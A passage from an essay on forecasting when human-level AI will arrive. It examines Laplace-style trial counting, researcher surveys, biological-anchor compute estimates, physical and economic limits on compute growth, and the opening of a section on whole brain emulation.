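The list is a weak basis for either figure. Several entries measure how long a technology took to spread after its invention. The steam engine entry runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power, and the solar panel entry runs from 1881 to 2017. Without those two and the similar entries for electrification and the internet, the average falls to about 56 years. The list is also biased toward successes, which makes the average too short. This bias is harder to correct because nobody has a comparable list of the goals that research fields pursued for decades and then abandoned. The supplement corrects for it by dividing the first-year chance by three, which is a guess.

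The other reference classes mostly set upper limits:

- *Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.* Davidson counts about ten that would transform society. If each had a high chance of success, the method would predict an implausible number of revolutions per decade, so the first-year chance should be below 1 in 100.
- *Developments that transformed work and society.* On the assumption that there have been only two in history, the chance should be below 1 in 130.
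- *Notable mathematical conjectures.* An open one has had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson has the best data for this class but finds it the least relevant.

The start date is also a choice. Someone might argue that the serious attempt began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2086 from 46% to 69%. If the chance of success in the first year is instead set at 1 in 300, the same move raises it only from 14% to 16%, because the failures before 2000 had barely lowered the estimate.

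People have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting the years from then instead of from 1956 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to about 3%, given a starting chance of 1 in 300. This estimate uses Davidson's method of weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which makes the whole period before 1956 equivalent to 139 to 220 modern years. Counting every year equally would make AGI soon look very unlikely, but it would treat a year in ancient Sumer as equal to a year in a modern laboratory.

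### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a dozen people work on a problem shouldn't count the same as a year in which 20,000 do. The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, found in 2019 that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by an average of 11.4% a year over two decades. Open Philanthropy lists other measures, which vary widely. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, while AI publications, according to OECD figures, have grown by 9% a year since 1980 but grew by only 3% a year in the 2010s. One count found 22,400 researchers who published in 2019, while a 2017 study by the Chinese company Tencent put the worldwide total at 200,000, probably because the two define "researcher" differently.

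Spending grew faster than staff, at least at Google's DeepMind, the best-known AI laboratory. DeepMind spent $483 million in 2018, about twice as much as the year before, with a staff of around 700.

More researchers don't bring proportionally more progress, because the easier discoveries tend to come first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research it takes to keep various technologies improving at a steady rate. In its best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes a passage from their work saying that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. At that pace, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep the economy growing steadily.

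Chips nevertheless kept improving for decades, because the number of researchers rose fast enough to make up for the harder problems. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same research, argues more generally that progress need not stagnate when ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

Davidson describes this contest with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

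*dA*/*dt* = δ*LA*^φ

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects researchers' productivity. It is positive if better tools make the work easier overall, and negative if the shortage of easy discoveries outweighs that benefit. In the 20th century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that φ is below 1.

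Solving the equation shows that *A* grows in proportion to *R*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is the total number of researcher-years to date. A 1% increase in *R* improves the technology by about 2% if φ is 0.5, but by only about half a percent if φ is −1. In both cases, progress depends on the *percentage* by which *R* grows, so Davidson counts each 1% increase as one trial. This method already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so a skeptic who cites Bloom and colleagues against it would be counting the same difficulty twice.

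If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the same number of trials occurs each year. Davidson considers a first-year chance of 1 in 300 reasonable for a field growing at a typical rate, which he takes to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. At 11% growth, AI research goes through about two and a half times as many trials a year. Counting trials by research growth instead of calendar years raises Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

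Over longer periods, the forecast depends heavily on whether the research workforce keeps growing. With growth of 11% a year, all the AI research ever done amounts to fewer than ten years of work by today's workforce. If the workforce stopped growing now, trials would become less and less frequent, because doubling the total would take about ten years, doubling it again another 20, and the next doubling another 40.

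### Running out of researchers

The number of AI researchers can't grow by 11% a year for two centuries. Starting from the 22,400 people who published in 2019, that rate would produce 100 million researchers by about 2100, or 1% of a world population of 10 billion. By 2146 the field would need nearly 13 billion people, more than demographers expect ever to be alive at one time.

The population will probably be shrinking by then. In 2024 the United Nations projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (IISD, *Global population to peak this century*). The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier (Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024). Some countries will shrink much sooner and faster. China's population is projected to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by the end of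 the century (AP, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, 2024).

Even this may be optimistic. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author in which the population peaks at only 9 billion in 2056. They find no clear sign that birth rates are settling in any of the more than 200 countries and territories they studied. They think even the highest national birth rates may eventually be too low to keep a population stable.

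The table below applies Davidson's method to several possible futures for the number of AI researchers. Each row assumes growth of 11% a year from 1956 to 2026 and a first-year chance of 1 in 300 for a field growing at the typical rate. A workforce that falls by 1% a year is a fairly pessimistic case. A population shrinks at about that pace if women average 1.6 children.

| Number of AI researchers after 2026 | By 2086 | By 2146 | By 2226 |
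|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 11% a year throughout | 24% | 39% | 51% |
| Grows 11% a year until 2100, then stays level | 24% | 32% | 34% |
| Grows 11% a year until 2100, then falls 1% a year | 24% | 32% | 33% |
| Grows 11% a year until 2056, then falls 1% a year | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 9% | 12% | 13% |

If researcher numbers have already leveled off in 2100, a steady fall after that due to population decline lowers the chance of AGI by 2226 by only about one percentage point. Most of the reduction comes from the end of growth, since even a constant workforce adds an ever smaller percentage to the research already done. Davidson finds the same pattern in a scenario where the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI has still not arrived is 67% after 150 years of effort, 60% after 300 and 41% after more than a million.

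Extending the horizon to 2226 helps the claim much less than it seems to if the effort can't keep growing. In most of these scenarios, nearly all the chance of success falls in the first 60 to 75 years, and the last 80 years add only a few percentage points.

Population is also a loose limit on AI research. Only about three in every million people published AI research in 2019, so governments and companies can train or hire more researchers for a long time before they run out of people. AI systems that do part of the research would loosen the limit further.

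Finally, Davidson counts trials by computing power, treating each 1% increase in the largest amount used to train a single system as one trial. This amount has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so the central estimate for 2036 rises again, to 15%. Davidson's overall forecast starts with a weight of 30% each on calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% on AGI being impossible. It then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest chance of arriving by 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The figure for 2100 ranges from 5% with cautious inputs to 35% with aggressive ones.

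### Asking researchers how far they have come

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose a first-trial probability can ask AI researchers about their progress instead. The economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked experts with about 20 years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered in that time. Most of the answers he collected between 2012 and 2017, reported in *AI Progress Estimate*, were between 5% and 10%. A field that covers 5% in 20 years would need 400 years in all at that rate. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

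The individual answers vary more than this summary implies. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%, and Thore Husfeldt put explanations that humans can understand at less than 0.5%, which implies 4,000 years or more. Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs that solve constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human ability 20 years earlier.

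AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. It assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The resulting arrival date is 2392 using Hanson's answers and 2056 using the 2016 survey.

Experience accounts for part of the difference. Among the 2016 respondents, the answers of those with less than ten years in their subfield imply 2044, and the answers of those with at least 20 years imply 2162. The second group had only eight people, so the exact year means little, but the direction is clear. The veterans may have averaged in the slower decades they had lived through. Newcomers may also have overrated the progress they had seen, perhaps because they had less to compare it with.

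The first explanation fits the other answers better. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, and dividing 20 years by a percentage ignores acceleration. If a field covered 5% of the distance in 20 years and its pace doubled every 20 years, it would finish the remaining 95% in about 68 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace. But of the nine Hanson respondents who gave a view on the pace, only four saw acceleration, while three saw a steady rate and two a slowdown.

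Some of the answers can already be checked against later progress. At a constant pace, Cardie's 20% puts human-level language processing in the 2090s. Henry Kautz, whom Hanson asked in 2016, said 10%, which puts it in the 2190s, though he had also noticed a marked acceleration over the previous five years. AI systems now take instructions in ordinary English and use them to write proofs and large computer programs. It is hard to believe that any remaining progress in language will take until the 2190s. The percentages were honest impressions, but nobody knew how much progress human-level ability would require, and a single new method could contribute more than the previous 20 years of work had.

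### Extrapolating civilization

Hanson also has a much broader argument, which starts from the growth of humanity's total capacity and doesn't depend on progress in any branch of AI. The human population doubled roughly every 100,000 years among foragers and about every 1,000 years among farmers. In the past century, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. Each change of era made growth something like 70 to 100 times faster, so another change of that size would bring a doubling every few months. The industrial era has gone through about as many doublings as the earlier ones, which suggests that the next era, if there is one, should begin within about a century.

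On this view, one can expect superintelligence "within centuries" without any special argument about machines, because civilization can already perform many mental tasks far better than it could 100,000 years ago, and its abilities should keep growing. In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson imagines the next 300 years bringing as much change as the last 100,000.

One method puts the next era a century or less away, while the other gives several centuries for the AI subfields. Both can be right only if something other than steady progress in those subfields starts the new era, such as brain emulation.

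The historical argument rests on just two changes of era, so predicting a third is little more than a guess. What it measures also changes from era to era. For foragers and farmers, growth in capacity was mostly population growth, which is about to stop. If total capacity is to keep growing at its old pace or faster, machines will have to supply most of the increase. Extrapolating the trend therefore means assuming that machines can do this, which is what the extrapolation was supposed to establish.

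Hanson's extrapolation could also hold even if the long-run claim is false. A civilization of ordinary people with good computers and good institutions could be vastly more capable than ours without containing a single superintelligent mind.

### Where counting trials goes wrong

Davidson's method avoids these assumptions, but its results depend on how one divides history into trials. In 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 71% chance of AGI by 2036 if each researcher-year counted as a trial, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and 20% if each calendar year did. Davidson has a good reason to reject the higher figure. If research kept growing exponentially and failed for 1,000 years, the researcher-year version would still give just as high a chance of AGI in the following year.

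A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online summary of Davidson's work, gives an even shorter forecast based on the number of qualified observers. If that number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival. At 11% annual growth, a doubling takes less than seven years, so an AI researcher who assumes they are a random member of the whole group should expect AGI very soon. This is the self-sampling assumption, which is no more reliable here than in the argument about evolution. The forecast also assumes that growth continues until AGI arrives. If the number of researchers levels off first, most of them could work in the long flat period afterward, with AGI still far away.

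The goal can also be split into parts. Suppose human-level AI still needs three separate abilities, people have been working on each since 1956, and success in one doesn't change the odds of success in the others. The chance of having all three is then the Laplace figure cubed, which gives 10% by 2086, 25% by 2146 and 40% by 2226. Assuming independence is extreme, since an advance such as a better learning method usually helps with many abilities at once. But someone who thinks two or three unrelated breakthroughs are missing should give much lower odds than someone who thinks only one is.

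A person in 1956 could reasonably have said that AI was unlikely to take only one year and unlikely to take 10,000, and the first-trial probability puts a number on that judgment. So a reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, goes too far in calling the approach useless and objecting that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense, let alone a probability for it. But reasonable people could have chosen numbers ten times higher or lower, and we can't tell from 70 years of failure which of them was right.

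The method's more serious fault is that it leaves out so much evidence. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that it hasn't yet succeeded, and asks what that person should believe. That person would make the same forecast whether the best program of 2026 could barely play checkers or fell just short of human level.

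In 2021 Davidson thought this missing evidence pointed to later dates, at least in the short run, because AI systems were then nowhere near able to run a company or do scientific research. Assuming that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 lowered the model's central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. 2025 has now passed without AGI, so the lower figure applies. Meanwhile, AI systems have started to prove open conjectures. A forecaster who relies on counting alone must become slightly more pessimistic after every year without human-level AI, even if AI improved a lot that year.

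## Computing power: how much is needed and how long it can grow

A forecast based only on years of failure leaves out computing power. The human brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence, and computers get faster every year. If we knew how much computation a brain does, we could extend the trend in computer speed to estimate when machines will match it. Hans Moravec began making forecasts of this kind in the 1970s, and the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was a much more elaborate version.

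### How much computation a brain does

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had already written robot vision software that does a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned like this:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
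- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with chips that did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support because nobody has measured that fraction, and a different fraction would have fit a different estimate equally well.

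The estimate had also grown over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls starting with 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s, based on a rough count of switching events in the brain. The first retina calculation, in the 1980s, gave 10¹³ when scaled up to the brain by number of neurons. Scaling by volume instead gave 10¹⁴, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, this hundredfold increase delays the predicted date by only ten years.

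Bostrom got a higher figure in 1998 by counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second and each signal contains five bits, the total is roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom treated this as close to an upper limit, since many neurons seem to fire together just to make a signal stand out from the noise.

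For the Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including both of these approaches. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second plausible, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. These figures are for matching what the brain can do, given the right software. Emulating a particular brain in detail could take far more, and a better design than the brain's could take less.

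Hardware of this speed already exists. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Human-level AI didn't arrive with them, so speed can't have been the only thing missing. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, argued in the 1970s that the computers of that time were already fast enough. He joked that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy was right that a fast computer is no use without a program, though Moravec was probably right that the machines of the 1970s were hopelessly slow, at a million operations per second.

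### From running a mind to training one

AI developers now make most of their programs by training neural networks, which means showing a network a huge number of examples and adjusting it a little after each batch. Training takes far more computation than running the finished network. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

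Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative model, and when somebody could afford it. As in Karnofsky's forecast, "transformative" meant having an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That standard is close to human-level AI, though the model need not do every task. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) came with a warning that the numbers were "very much in flux", but many people in AI safety and governance relied on them.

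Nobody knows how much computing power training will require, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology, which she called biological anchors. *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide by Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, gives the median and weight for each. The figures assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
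| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from episodes of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, episodes of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, episodes of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

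The last 10% of the weight is for the possibility that all six are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the most natural but probably the least realistic. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32. Google used more than that in 2022 to train the language model PaLM, which was far below human level. Cotra had already set her median estimate 10,000 times higher, partly because the things engineers build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

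For the three horizon anchors, the training requirement is roughly a product:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The last factor is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether an adjustment made the network better or worse. One sentence may be enough for a true-or-false quiz, but if the network is learning to run a company, it might take a year to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered this factor the largest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for the spread from 10³² to 10³⁷.

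The evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing speed of a nematode worm. The resulting compute estimate is toward the low end of the range Shulman and Bostrom estimated for rerunning evolution on a computer.

Cotra then projected what a developer could afford, using three trends:

- Better algorithms halve the computation that a task requires every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
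- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

Combining these with the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, leaving a 22% chance that it arrives later or never.

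The model gives little reason to expect most of that 22% to arrive by 2226. Prices that halve every 2.5 years take 50 years to fall a millionfold, so both the price trend and the spending trend end well before 2100. After that, the largest affordable training run grows barely faster than the economy, and the chance of success levels off, much as it does in Davidson's calculation when the number of researchers stops growing. But Cotra thought the model was too pessimistic about the distant future because, given that much time, researchers would probably find some way to build AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

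### Faster growth than the forecast allowed

Effective compute has grown much faster since 2020 than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements, based on data from 2020 to 2025. The computation available for the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms have become 3.0 times as efficient each year. Effective compute has therefore grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold.

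Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, the part Cotra had admitted spending the least time on. The estimate relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to every two to three years, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimize for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. The measured halving time is under eight months, so even 16 months would have been too slow. As Astral Codex Ten explains, algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on hard ones, and recognizing the objects in the study's photographs had become easy.

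GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If training compute grew 10.7-fold a year for six years, the largest training run of 2026 would be equivalent to roughly 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is more than the lifetime anchor. If growth continued at the same rate, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in about three more years, the medium in five, the long in eight and the evolution anchor in twelve.

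Cotra has moved to earlier dates more than once. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The dates moved partly because progress had been surprisingly fast and partly because Cotra had lowered the requirements. A model that automates most AI research might be enough, because it could help develop the remaining capabilities, and it might learn to do that research from short episodes. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the year ahead. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecasts about software engineering already looked "much too conservative". A few months later, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reported that AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems. This put in doubt the January forecast that no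 AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year.

The METR tests also bear on the anchors, though it is hard to say which way. Astral Codex Ten reads them as ruling out the shortest horizons, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But METR measures how long a finished system can work, while Cotra's horizon refers to how much experience each training example requires. A network may learn from short episodes and still complete long tasks. If current systems got this far that way, the longer anchors, which require more computing power, look less necessary than in 2020.

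### When the growth has to slow

Nobody can multiply effective compute by ten every year for long. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and that cost triples every year, it would reach $300 billion in just over five years. That is 1% of an economy the size of the United States, which was Cotra's limit on spending. A government that treated AI like a war might spend several times more, but each further tripling would sustain that growth for only one more year.

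Electricity would run short somewhat later. If a training site draws one gigawatt today, its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and its chips become 40% more efficient each year, then after 14 years it would use as much electricity as the whole world does now. Chip production is a third limit. The largest training run can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, by taking a larger share of them or by running for longer. But its share can't exceed 100%, and a run that takes years would be out of date before it finished.

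Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that growth in computing power would start slowing around 2029. The year is uncertain, but growth will slow at some point unless AI itself starts to speed up the economy or chipmaking.

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much effective compute as today's largest training run. On the rough figures above, that would be about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, between the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. The wait in years is ln(1,000,000) divided by ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the yearly growth rate of effective compute and ln is the natural logarithm.

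| Growth in effective compute | Time to close a millionfold gap | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold a year | 6 years | 2032 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 15 years | 2041 |
| 20% a year | 76 years | 2102 |
| 7% a year | 204 years | 2230 |

Two people can agree exactly on what human-level AI requires and still disagree by two centuries about when it will arrive, because a long slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay it without making it unreachable. Effective compute would have to grow by an average of about 26% a year to close the gap by 2086, 12% to close it by 2146, and just over 7% to close it by 2226.

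Five more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would reduce a millionfold gap to about 10,000-fold. Closing the rest would then take 51 years at 20% annual growth, for a total of 56, or 136 years at 7%, for a total of 141. Human-level AI could therefore still arrive within 60 years despite a sharp slowdown around 2030, but only if growth after that stayed near 20%.

Once spending reaches its limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, that growth alone would take 467 years to close the full gap. The rest has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so the forecast depends on how long those can keep improving. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticized Cotra's model on these grounds, calling it a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten replies that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. That may be right, but it doesn't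 address what happens if the current boom falls short, which is when the later dates of the long-run claim matter.

### Physical ceilings

People have often predicted too early that progress in chips would end. Moravec describes engineers warning in the mid-1970s that components three micrometers across were close to the smallest possible, and a second wave of such warnings in 1996, at 0.1 micrometers. Both times, chipmakers found ways around the obstacles.

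Physics does set some limits, though. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Carlsmith uses this limit to check the brain estimates. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this bound.

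Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each FLOP takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But each FLOP involves many logic gates, and if it erases about 1,000 bits, the gap is about 240,000-fold. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient.

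Ordinary transistors will never close most of that gap. Chips represent bits as voltages on wires, and charging and discharging a single micrometer of wire at 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 30,000 times Landauer's minimum. Engineers can shorten the wires and lower the voltage, but if the voltage is too low, transistors leak current even when they are off. Further progress would then require a different kind of device. In principle, reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could go below Landauer's minimum, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

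The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At the H100's efficiency, a training run of 10³² FLOP, the median for the short-horizon anchor, would use about eight months of the world's electricity. The medium-horizon anchor would use 200 years' worth, and the evolution anchor more than 600 million years' worth. Even at Landauer's minimum, with 1,000 bits erased per FLOP, the evolution anchor would use about 2,700 years' worth. So hardware improvements alone won't make it practical to rerun evolution by brute force.

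Better algorithms change these numbers more than better chips are likely to. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, they now need about 700 times less computation. That would cut the medium-horizon run from 200 years of the world's electricity to about three months, and chips 100 times as efficient would then cut it to one day.

Nobody knows the limit to algorithmic progress, but the brain gives some idea of what is possible. It runs on 20 watts, which adds up to about 5,600 kilowatt-hours from birth to the age of 32, roughly what an American home uses in six months. A child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so this figure understates the energy needed to learn from scratch. Still, the brain shows that a physical system can learn to think like an adult on very little energy.

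Exponential growth must eventually end. Bostrom points out that even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the cube of time. That limit is too distant to affect the next 200 years.

### Whether an anchor can fix a date

Yudkowsky thinks all these comparisons with biology are a mistake. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive the year computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute.

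On this view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the first but almost no information about the other two. They can predict that the requirement falls as knowledge grows, so an estimate based on evolution's methods, or on the AI methods of 2020, is probably too high. Averaging several such estimates with wide error bars doesn't correct this bias.

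Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress on the past. The rate implied that researchers could have matched any AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing power. That is hard to believe, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. Researchers have since measured a threefold yearly rate, which would raise the multiple from 50 to about 14 million. Yudkowsky was right that 50 was far too low. Using a single number may also be wrong, because some old methods would fail however much computing power they had.

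Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts much of this and doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modeled. But Karnofsky argues that if such training would work, somebody will use it once it is affordable, unless they find a cheaper method first. The anchors therefore give a rough *latest* date, and new ideas can only bring it forward. On Cotra's projections, developers would be "swimming in compute" by 2060. Karnofsky could understand someone giving transformative AI a 25% chance by then, or a one-in-three chance by 2100, but not lower.

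This reply works only if the expensive route leads to transformative AI at all. Karnofsky concedes that it might not, for example if nobody can find enough training data for some crucial task. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that networks like GPT-3 would not get much better than GPT-3, however large they became. Systems descended from GPT-3 now prove open conjectures. This isn't a clean test of his prediction, because developers have added new kinds of training, but according to Astral Codex Ten, no change since 2021 has been as fundamental as the one Yudkowsky expected. The evidence so far favors Karnofsky's view that the anchors are a poor guide to the exact year but good evidence that a very long wait would need an explanation.

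Moravec's and Bostrom's hardware forecasts have held up well. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that in 2005. He expected 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and Fugaku had passed it by 2020. Moravec expected cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s, and in 2020 a $10,000 chip could already perform the 10¹⁴ operations per second he estimated this would take.

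Their software forecasts did worse. Bostrom guessed in 1998 that by about 2012 neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic learning principles well enough for programmers to copy them, but this didn't happen. Programmers instead made rapid progress with backpropagation, a training method that Bostrom had dismissed because it "doesn't scale well". Their forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human intelligence are still open. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected machines to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence by 2033, though in 2008 he put the chance of that below 50%.

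Cotra's median of 2050 now looks too late. In 2023 Davidson added AI's help with its own development to the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, the analyst John Crox then replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measured ones and got 2030. Correcting one or two inputs moved the date this far, which is a reason to distrust the new date as well. If growth in effective compute slows to 20% a year when human-level AI still needs 10,000 times more, the same kind of model would put its arrival about half a century after the slowdown.

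## Copying the brain: whole brain emulation

Anyone forecasting when training will produce human-level AI has to guess how much computing power that will take and which ideas are still missing. Whole brain emulation avoids much of this guesswork. Engineers would need to know how each part of the brain responds to its neighbors, but not why the whole brain is intelligent.

That makes emulation especially relevant to a forecast covering two centuries. If machine learning reached its limits in the 2030s and no better idea followed, people could still improve microscopes and computers for decades, until they could copy a working brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a 2007 workshop in Oxford, notes that AI researchers have no clear measure of how far they are from success. Emulation, by contrast, has a well-defined goal, and extending existing technology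 might be enough to reach it.

Whoever made the first emulation could run as many copies of it as their computers could handle. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing Hanson's work on this point, write that the economic impact could be immense. Emulation could therefore start the next era of growth in Hanson's extrapolation.

### The 2008 roadmap

The roadmap has three steps:

1. *Scanning.* Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers across, so the images have to show details of about 5 nanometers.
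2. *Translation.* Software aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves.
3. *Simulation.* A computer updates the state of every part thousands of times a second, and exchanges signals with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body and surroundings to take only a small fraction of the computing power.

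Emulation works only if a model can leave out everything below some level of detail. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid. If the brain is like the fluid, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 possible levels, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Most workshop participants expected level 4, 5 or 6 to be enough, though two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

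| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Individual neurons, their firing and their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
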